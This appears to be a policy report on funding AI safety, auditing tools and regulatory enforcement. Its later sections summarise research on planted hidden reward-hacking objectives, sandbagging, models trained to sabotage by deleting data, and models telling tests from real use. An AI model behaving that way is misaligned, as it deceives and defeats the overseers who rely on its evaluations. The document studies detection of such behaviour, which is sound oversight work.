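### Competition, tested on OpenAI's promise

Competition may keep companies from spending as much on safety as they think they should. Jones described their position to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all slowed down. A company that moves staff and chips to safety falls behind, and the danger remains because its rivals carry on. If this is right, companies can be expected to break or weaken expensive promises under competitive pressure, and to keep promises more readily when they bind every company.

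In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment as its main effort on the problem, and dissolved it in May 2024.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never got close to 20%. Kahn also reported that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that OpenAI did not respond to questions. According to Tech Brew's account of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

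How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it was due 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. If very little was due until the last year, OpenAI was not yet behind schedule after ten months, although dissolving the team made the promise hard to keep. The 20% was also a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute then tripled in a year, the full 20% would have been less than 7% of the new total. An outside auditor would have had to settle these points before checking the promise, and OpenAI had not settled them with its own staff.

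The episode is weaker evidence about competition than it first appears. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, complained when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure. But most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. They also said that nobody else on the team had the standing to get compute for it. One source disagreed and said the trouble had existed from the start. A company without rivals might have treated the team the same way if it had impatient customers and a divided board.

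### Promises that depend on rivals

The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index offers more direct evidence. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came near specified danger levels. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to theirs. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. All three made their support conditional on other well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify, as one would expect of companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

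Companies that just wanted to carry on might also blame competition, since rivals make a convenient excuse. The change doesn't prove that competition reduced safety spending either, because a pledge to pause doesn't set a research budget. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore call for some caution, but the finding about pledges needs less, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

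The grades fit a simple story about competition less well. Anthropic (2.66 on a scale up to 4.3), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got the highest grades, although they compete at the front of the field. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies that are behind may skip more safety work to catch up, or the leaders may have more money for safety and for publishing what they do. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own, whose customers choose their own controls.

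If competition leads companies to spend too little on this work, asking each one to spend more will not do much. A rule that binds all of them would be more effective, if each company can be confident that the others are complying. Enforcement tools can provide that confidence, so in a competitive industry they are worth more than the fines they might bring in.

### Regulators make poor customers

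A start-up that wants to sell bias tests to market surveillance authorities has few possible customers, and most of them have small budgets. It must also wait longer for their business, because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027. A start-up that had planned for the earlier date must pay its staff for another sixteen months before an authority has any duty to check. Selling compliance software to vendors instead would be sensible, since they have more money and want to prepare early, but such software helps vendors fill in their documentation, which is different from a test that could expose faults in their products.

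Bengio and colleagues argue that public bodies overseeing AI need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any current plan gives them. Bigger budgets and firm orders would both make regulators better customers. Bengio and colleagues mention one form of order, the advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product at an agreed price if someone develops one that meets a set specification. Governments have used such commitments for vaccines. Authorities in several EU countries could jointly order a bias test, which would also reduce the temptation for each to wait for the others. They would first have to agree on what the test should measure, and work on the harmonised standards has been slow to settle this.

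### Who should pay the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. In AI, the Future of Life Institute concluded that payments from developers already limit the independence of outside testing, and it named OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that pay. The AI Act has the same conflict, because providers normally pay the notified bodies that assess them.

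Companies can still pay for audits without choosing the auditor. They could pay into a pool, and a regulator could appoint auditors and pay them from it, so that auditors would not lose business by writing harsh reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* also considers industry-wide levies and payments from insurers or from business customers in sensitive sectors. It favours looking more closely at regulators and insurers as payers, because both want an accurate assessment of risk.

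Insurers have a strong interest in accuracy, but only about losses they have to cover. If rejected applicants never sue, discrimination costs the insurer nothing, so the insurer has no reason to pay an auditor to look for it. Insurance is therefore more promising for data breaches, where claims are frequent, than for bias. A regulator's pool doesn't have this gap, though the regulator needs staff who can recognise a good audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is limited evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

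### The case against a shortage

Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for much of this work. A bank won't keep buying a model that leaks customers' data or invents figures, and a lawsuit or public failure can cost a developer far more than testing. New York City's rule on hiring tools has already created paying customers for bias audits. As laws come into force elsewhere, demand should grow without subsidies. Public money might then replace private spending instead of adding to it.

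Some safety work also makes models more useful, as training on people's ratings did. Companies will fund such work without encouragement, and a government that subsidised it could accidentally speed up capabilities. In Gan's model, a fixed rule for dividing compute has little downside even if the regulator doesn't know in advance how safety research works, but this no longer holds if safety research also advances capabilities.

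The field may also lack people more than money. Few researchers understand both advanced models and the law, and it takes years to train more. If funding doubled, much of the extra money could go into higher salaries for the same people. Foundations also need experienced staff to judge proposals, and those that spend faster than they can judge will fund worse projects. In Jones's terms, the next dollar would have low effectiveness, which was one of the two things that could reduce the best budget to zero.

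These arguments are good, but they don't apply equally to all safety work. Customers notice unreliable answers, so the market will probably pay for reliability. Customers are much less likely to notice discrimination against people they reject, and no vendor has an obvious commercial reason to develop a test that would show its own product is unlawful. A shortage is therefore most plausible in work that serves outsiders or inspectors.

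The evidence on whether the field is short of people or money is mixed. AISI's Alignment Project did not fund 41 of the proposals it shortlisted, which suggests that some researchers were short of money. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, though it still had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it. Funding for doctoral places and secure jobs also increases the number of researchers over time. A shortage of researchers is therefore a stronger objection to a sudden tenfold increase in funding than to steady growth.

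### A third of the budget, and other remedies

Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities, although it would still allow twice as much spending on capabilities. They do not derive the fraction from estimates of costs and benefits, and it is best read as a demand for a large change in priorities. Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, which was 6% in one week of July 2026, would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

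As a legal rule, the proposal would deal directly with competition, since every company would have to give up the same share. But it would be hard to enforce. Gan notes that computing power can be counted and that cloud companies can tell training a model from serving customers, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. The required third also covers a wide range of work, from making models robust to testing them for dangerous abilities. A company could spend all of it on improving its own models and produce nothing that a regulator could use.

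The money would also be hard to absorb. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill for 2026 went to research, a third of that research spending would be about $8 billion. That is nearly $14 million for each of the roughly 600 people who did technical safety research worldwide in 2025. Large experiments could use up some of it without more staff, but a gradual increase would be easier to spend well.

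The loss to customers also depends on where a company finds the compute. Gan calculates that once research has more than about 64% of the total, customers lose less for each reduction in risk if the compute comes from capability research rather than from the share that serves them. In the 2026 accounts of one leading laboratory, at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, the company should take compute from capability research first.

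The other remedies ask less of a company's research budget.

| Remedy | Who pays | Problem it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy or supervisory fee | AI companies | Small regulators; auditors who depend on their clients | Revenue depends heavily on what is taxed |
| Public grants and prizes | Taxpayers | Tests that everyone can use | Funding often ends before maintenance begins |
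| Public procurement | Government buyers | Buyers who cannot see safety | Reaches only companies that sell to the state |
| Liability | Companies that cause harm | Harm to outsiders | Victims need evidence that they rarely have |

A levy or fee has an advantage over a minimum share, particularly for enforcement tools, because the companies pay but do not choose the projects. Even a charge of 0.1% on OpenAI's $50 billion would raise $50 million, about five times CAISI's budget. Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on the chips used for AI. That tax would be simple to collect, but companies that use the chips to select advertisements would also pay it.

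The EU already charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act. The Act caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI company can spend tens of billions on compute and still make a loss, so a fee for AI supervision would have to use a different base, such as turnover or computing power.

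## What surveys of tools and auditors found

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues compiled an inventory of 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who conduct audits or build tools for them (*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, 2024). A later version of the inventory has 435 tools, according to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025).

The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms, universities and non-profits. The researchers started with people they knew and followed up referrals. Of the 27 interviews (some with several people), 22 were in North America and five in Europe. The researchers collected the tools between August 2022 and September 2023, first from audit studies, news articles and government reports, then through searches in English, and they acknowledge that they probably missed tools in other languages. They defined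 "tool" broadly, as anything people use to conduct an audit, so a two-page statement of principles and a working program each count as a tool.

| Stage of an audit | What the tools are for | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems to audit and harms to look for | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choosing the principles and criteria | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Getting data or access through a channel the company runs | 12 |
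| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining what the system does | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting the results to others | 2 |
| Advocacy | Pressing for change after the audit | 13 |

The counts add up to 412 because some tools serve more than one stage. Standards and performance analysis account for 300 of these, while harms discovery, communication and advocacy together account for 58. A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher counts for six of the seven stages, but the pattern is the same.

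The 184 standards tools are less useful to an inspector than one might expect from their number. They include 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments, and only 8% of the 184 contain any code or data. Some interviewees found these documents too vague, and others complained that they covered little besides fairness. One auditor at a non-profit was nervous that laws were adopting the language of audits without answering the question "What are we auditing for?" The bias duty in the EU's AI Act also leaves this open, because it doesn't specify which statistic to use to measure bias.

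A small number of tools doesn't always mean that many more are needed. One good public register of audit results might be enough for a whole country, and auditors can present their results with ordinary charts and slides, which nobody would list as AI audit tools. A large number of tools can also leave a need unmet, since even a hundred fairness programs can't be used to determine which definition of fairness the law requires.

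### Needs that no tool met

Auditors wanted help with cleaning and managing data. A government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", along with what their columns mean and whether it makes sense to join them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for this part of an audit, and saw none mentioned in their interviews or in the audit reports they read. General data-cleaning software exists, and they could have counted it, since they counted Selenium, a general program for automating web browsers. Still, a market surveillance authority that demands a hiring vendor's data sets will face this work immediately. More money could help, because the obstacle is mostly labour and engineering.

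The surveys also found no registry of audit reports, so an inspector examining a hiring product has no single place to look up what earlier auditors found. Building a registry should be cheap, but auditors and companies would have to submit their reports, and a company with a bad result is unlikely to volunteer it. A registry therefore probably needs a legal duty to submit reports more than it needs research funding.

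The third unmet need was access that the audited company can't withdraw. One journalist wanted an "inspectability API", a standard interface that online platforms would have to provide so that researchers could test them with different user profiles and locations. For-profit companies built nine of the 12 transparency tools in the inventory, and access through them depends on the companies' goodwill. Interviewees pointed out that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for data that auditors had previously collected through the platforms' interfaces.

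European authorities have legal rights to documents and data, so this problem affects them less than it affects journalists and academics. But an authority needs sufficient reason to open an evaluation, and that reason may well come from outsiders, who take legal risks to provide it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. Legal protection for such research would cost little and could give regulators more cases to pursue.

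### Whether the listed tools work

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked whether the makers of 226 tools mentioned any evidence of usability or effectiveness. They did so for only about 82 tools (36.3%), even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence.

Most of these tools help designers and developers work on data, build models and test them. Kuehnert and colleagues left out tools meant for governments, so the 36.3% isn't an estimate for regulators' tools. Their review also isn't fully independent of the earlier inventory, because they went through its tools when compiling their own list. Both reviews still found plenty of help for people who build and measure models, and much less for people affected by them.

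A tool can be popular without good evidence that it works. SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, was the most popular performance analysis tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They cite critics who argue that its numbers are easy to misuse, yet official guidance often suggests explanation tools of this kind.

Tools also stop working, so an entry in the inventory may describe a program that no longer runs. The journalist who wanted the inspectability API said that programs for collecting data from websites "break all the time" and take a lot of work to maintain, and suggested putting expiry dates on tools. Interviewees wanted funders to pay for several years of maintenance.

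A tool that works well can still fail in a legal dispute if its owner keeps the method secret. Of the performance analysis tools in the inventory, 30% were proprietary, as were 42% of those that explain a model's behaviour.

Following a recognised standard doesn't guarantee a sound test either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, particularly mixtures from several people. It compares the laboratories' validation of the software with the standard they follow, at five stages of an audit, from setting its scope to communicating the results. The validation fell short of the standard's aims, and the standard's design allowed this. Europe's harmonised standards could have the same flaw, with worse consequences, because a product that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

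### Six capacities and four targets

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the technical problems that hinder people who govern AI from doing what they need to do, whereas inventories count tools that already exist. The paper leaves out work that only makes systems safer or more capable, so its list matches enforcement tools more closely than most definitions of safety research do.

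Their taxonomy is a grid of six capacities and four targets. The capacities are assessment (evaluating a system and its effects), access (getting to the system and the relevant data), verification (checking claims about it), security (protecting its parts from theft and tampering), operationalisation (turning legal and ethical goals into technical requirements) and ecosystem monitoring (following how AI develops and spreads). The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. For example, verification of data means checking what a model was trained on, and verification of compute means checking what a set of chips was used for. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring cover all four targets.

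The questions in the table below are examples based on the AI Act, and the missing tools come from Reuel and colleagues.

| Capacity | A regulator's question | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Which training records led hiring software to score women lower? | A reliable way to trace a model's behaviour to its data |
| Access | Can an outside expert study applicants' records without learning who they are? | Access to data sets that preserves privacy |
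| Verification | Did a training run really stay below 10^25 operations? | A way to confirm what the chips computed |
| Security | Can someone who downloads an open model remove its safeguards? | Models that resist modification |
| Operationalisation | What accuracy is "appropriate" for hiring software? | A method for turning legal goals into measurable requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Which products contain a model that turned out to be faulty? | A map of the AI supply chain |

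The audit inventory has no separate stage for verification, and auditors there mostly measure a system's behaviour themselves. Verification is at least as important for the AI Office, because the Office's checks start with documents the provider wrote. If a provider undercounts the operations used in training, the Office can demand the provider's records but has no reliable way to check them against what the hardware did.

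The grid doesn't rank the tools by funding priority. Reuel and colleagues call many of them speculative and don't claim that anyone can build them. Some would also conflict with each other. Giving more outsiders access to a model, for instance, creates more opportunities to steal it. A mechanism that reports how advanced chips are being used could help a regulator find an undeclared training run, but could also help a government spy on legitimate users.

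### What developers report

Companies may not publish test results even when tests exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists which benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) developers reported for seven leading models. All seven date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced most of them.

The report covers seven models and two sets of nine benchmarks, one for capabilities in subjects such as mathematics and programming and the other for responsible AI. Each set therefore has 63 possible entries. Developers reported 36 of the capability results and five of the responsible AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large. The developers of Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick reported no responsible AI results, and Grok 4.1 had no entries in either set. The benchmarks that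 developers mostly skipped include BBQ, which tests for social bias, and HarmBench, which tests whether a model can be provoked into harmful answers.

Stanford HAI notes that developers test for these things internally but rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks. One legitimate reason is that fairness depends on the use, so a measure that suits hiring software may be wrong for medical diagnosis. Another is that some older tests no longer distinguish between the best models. For example, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a suite that includes BBQ and HarmBench.

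Harder tests exist, but regulators can't always use the results. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes a trial version of a test in which users try to get round a model's safeguards. Nearly every model's safety score dropped under attack, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons published these results with numbers in place of the models' names, so a regulator can't tell from them which products to investigate.

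### Why the transparency score fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how many of 100 items they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

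The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the 100 items and scored a different set of companies. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which they scored for the first time, the 2025 average would have been about 46, still well below 58. Most returning companies also lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of these losses may reflect harder questions. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of a company disclosing less, because it reported the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

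Cooperation with the researchers also affects a company's score. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and many used it to disclose information for the first time. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company that stopped submitting reports could lose points without withdrawing anything it had already published.

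The index is more useful for showing what companies don't disclose. On average they disclosed 15% of the items on training data properties, such as size and languages, and 26% of those on compute. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so an authority should be cautious about relying on published results.

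The AI Office can demand much of this information in private, and a low public score doesn't mean a company will refuse. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for outside researchers and for businesses choosing a model. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to increase disclosure on many of these subjects, which is an argument for legal duties to publish. Research grants wouldn't change what companies are willing to reveal.

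### Gaps that have narrowed, and new ones

More information about harm from AI is available now than when the 2024 inventory appeared. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. The OECD's software collects news reports in several languages, whereas human editors review each case for the database. Because the methods differ so much, neither total is a good measure of how often AI causes harm.

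In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) call the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. If companies had to use the same template, an authority could more easily notice that several complaints concern the same product.

Some new work addresses audit communication, the stage with only two tools. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a prototype that passes audit records to the people who must act on them, and examines what else those people need to know before they act. Only four practitioners, all from e-commerce, took part in that part of the study, so it is an early design test. Researchers are also trying to automate the step of turning legal text into checks. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), for example, links gaps in a company's questionnaire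 answers to provisions of the AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside assessments as increasingly rigorous but still well short of the best practice in other industries.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other software, have created new work for auditors. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that most public agent code is poorly prepared for audits after release. Its evidence includes a security scan of six well-known open-source projects. General security scanners also missed every test case of one kind of flaw, which occurs in the settings that connect agents to other software. This evidence is indirect, since a program can have security holes and still keep the records an auditor needs. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index team, 36% of organisations named gaps in responsible AI tools and controls as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale. For responsible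 AI in general, more organisations cited a lack of knowledge and training (59%) than a lack of money or other resources (48%).

Language is another gap, particularly for the EU, which has 24 official languages. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop talk that draws on the same 35 interviews, reports that language models performed unevenly on tests built in six languages. The differences can be large even within one language. According to Stanford HAI, Mistral Medium 3.1 got 90.0% of the answers right on a reasoning test in standard Slovenian but only 53.2% in the Cerkno dialect. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. An authority can't assume that a model that passes a test in English would pass it in the EU's other official languages.

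## Experiments on auditing AI models

Researchers have tested whether auditors can use auditing tools to find what is wrong with a model. They plant a fault in the model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. Auditors did well when the fault was visible in the model's behaviour, and usually much worse when the researchers had trained the model to conceal it. In one experiment, auditors also wrongly judged every sound model they examined to be faulty.

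### An audit, step by step

Suppose an authority wants to know whether a general-purpose model helps people break into computer networks. The auditor first has to choose a measure, such as how often the model provides working attack code when asked, and decide what rate is too high. The auditor then decides what access to the model the test needs. Asking the model questions may be enough to check its safeguards, but finding out what it could do without them may require retraining it.

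The auditor next aims to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. The auditor tries different prompts, gives the model software tools and allows several attempts, because a determined attacker could get more from the model than a single plain question would show. A person or a program then scores the answers, and the auditor calculates how much chance could have affected the score. The report should give the model version, the auditor's access, the effort spent on elicitation and the margin of error, because a finding that a model "cannot" do something means little without them.

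The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source toolkit for testing language models. A dataset holds the questions, a "solver" puts them to the model (with tools or over several turns if needed), and a "scorer" marks the answers, sometimes using another model. Auditors can read the log of each test in a viewer. The institute also supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model. An authority can therefore start testing without writing its own software, though it still has to choose which property to test and what threshold to apply.

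The number of tests limits which failure rates an audit can rule out. If a model fails at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. A model that receives a million such requests a day could pass the audit and still fail about 1,000 times a day. In general, the lowest rate an auditor can rule out this way is about three divided by the number of tests, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

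The true upper limit on the failure rate is often higher. If the 3,000 tests are variations on 30 scenarios, they may be little more informative than 30 tests, which would leave a failure rate of nearly 10% possible. If the scorer detects only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real requests, but attackers pick the requests most likely to work.

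### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques an auditor can use at each level of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Test sets, manual attacks, automated attacks that need only the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
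| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, but not to copy its parameters | Stronger attacks that use the model's internal calculations, study of its internal workings, retraining |
| White-box | Everything inside the model | Copying the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Checks of the data and methods, better-aimed tests |

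One argument against relying on black-box access is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and can miss a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

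*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. If a law forbids a certain output, a black-box test that produces it is good evidence of a breach, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of compliance.

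Developers object that deeper access endangers their secrets. The parameters of a leading model are expensive to produce, and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards. When lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

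Theft is a real risk, mainly when auditors are given a copy of the model. De facto white-box access lets them use every technique that full white-box access allows, without letting them copy the parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest providing it through a controlled interface on the developer's servers or in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks. The AI Office can already demand access to a model's weights, so the practical question is how developers can provide it safely.

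### Games with a hidden fault

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not reveal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting how training scores answers instead of doing the task well. Four teams with different access to the model investigated it without knowing the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it.

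The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. People also can't replay the game once they know the answer. The game used only one model, and there was something to find in it, so the game couldn't measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model scores worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters for any rule that depends on what a model can do, because a dangerous model could pass as a weak one. A "red team" prepared five models, two that concealed part of their ability and three sound ones. It gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. A "blue team" of three or four people then had to decide which models were sandbagging.

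In the first phase, the blue team could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not retrain them. After 160 person-hours, it classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

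Retraining was still the most useful technique. Retraining on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbagging models to their full ability. It sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Retraining gives a better estimate of ability either way, which could be enough for a regulator who only needs to know what a model can do, but proving that a company deceived the regulator would require more evidence.

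The red team trained its models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. Sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier or harder to detect. The experiment also had only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to give a reliable error rate. Despite these limits, the false alarms alone are a reason not to base a fine on this kind of finding yet.

### Automated auditors

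Unlike people, AI agents can play the same game many times from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports results for three such agents. One of them, an investigator agent, played the game from Marks and colleagues and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

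Another agent built tests for behaviours that the researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model without knowing what to look for and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The 88% figure is the most relevant to a regulator checking compliance with a specific legal duty, because the law at least partly defines what to look for.

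Anthropic developed and tested its investigator on the same game, so 13% and 42% may be too favourable. Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test of 56 models by training in 14 behaviours, each in four different ways. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. With an ordinary chat interface, their agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

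That tool doesn't need access to the model's internals. Tools that do examine them helped with some models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at auditing the models more strongly trained not to confess. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a tool that breaks down the model's internal activity, and in 15 with a prompt-based tool.

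These results qualify but don't refute the argument for white-box access. In Anthropic's experiment, tools for studying the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored a useful tool, followed false leads from a noisy one, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Part of any research funding should therefore go to making existing techniques usable.

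The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group real hidden faults would resemble. The success rates are also generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. An inspector who made ten accusations, at least nine of them wrong, would have a weak case.

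In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent and a person audit five versions of Anthropic's Claude together. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally does such audits for Anthropic then classified all five models correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries and average scores hid the clearest evidence among thousands of milder oddities.

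This task was easier than finding a concealed objective because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The test was also very small. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 tests, three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms on two models are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

| Experiment | Auditor | Faults found | False alarms |
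|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden objective (2025) | Four human teams | By 3 of the 4 teams | Not measured |
| The same objective (2025) | AI agent | In 13% of runs; 42% with combined runs | Not measured |
| Sandbagging, without retraining (2025) | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 sound models |
| Overt sabotage (2026) | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 (agent alone: 1 of 3) | 0 of 2 sound models |
| 14 behaviours in 56 models (2026) | AI agent | In 35.5% of runs; 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |

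Most of these experiments don't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to an authority that has to defend its decisions in court. Including more models without flaws in the games would be an easy improvement.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit predicts a model's real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

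*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models classified a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top score means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest, so models released since then probably score higher.

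These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, which they may never do unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. A model that recognises a test also may not act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

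As legal evidence, a good result on an obvious test shows only how the model behaves when it can detect that it is being tested. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is, and an authority could require this in a provider's documentation. The authority could also compare the results with logs from real use.

The AI Act calls for standardised protocols, but standardisation makes the problem harder because a well-known public test is easy to recognise and train for. A standard could set the method and the threshold while an independent body keeps the questions secret and replaces them regularly.

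### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A company could have one model audited and serve its customers another. This might be innocent, for instance if the company compresses the model after the audit to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how hard it is to detect such a switch from outside. A dishonest company can mix answers from the audited model with answers from a cheaper one, or use the audited model only for questions that look like a test.

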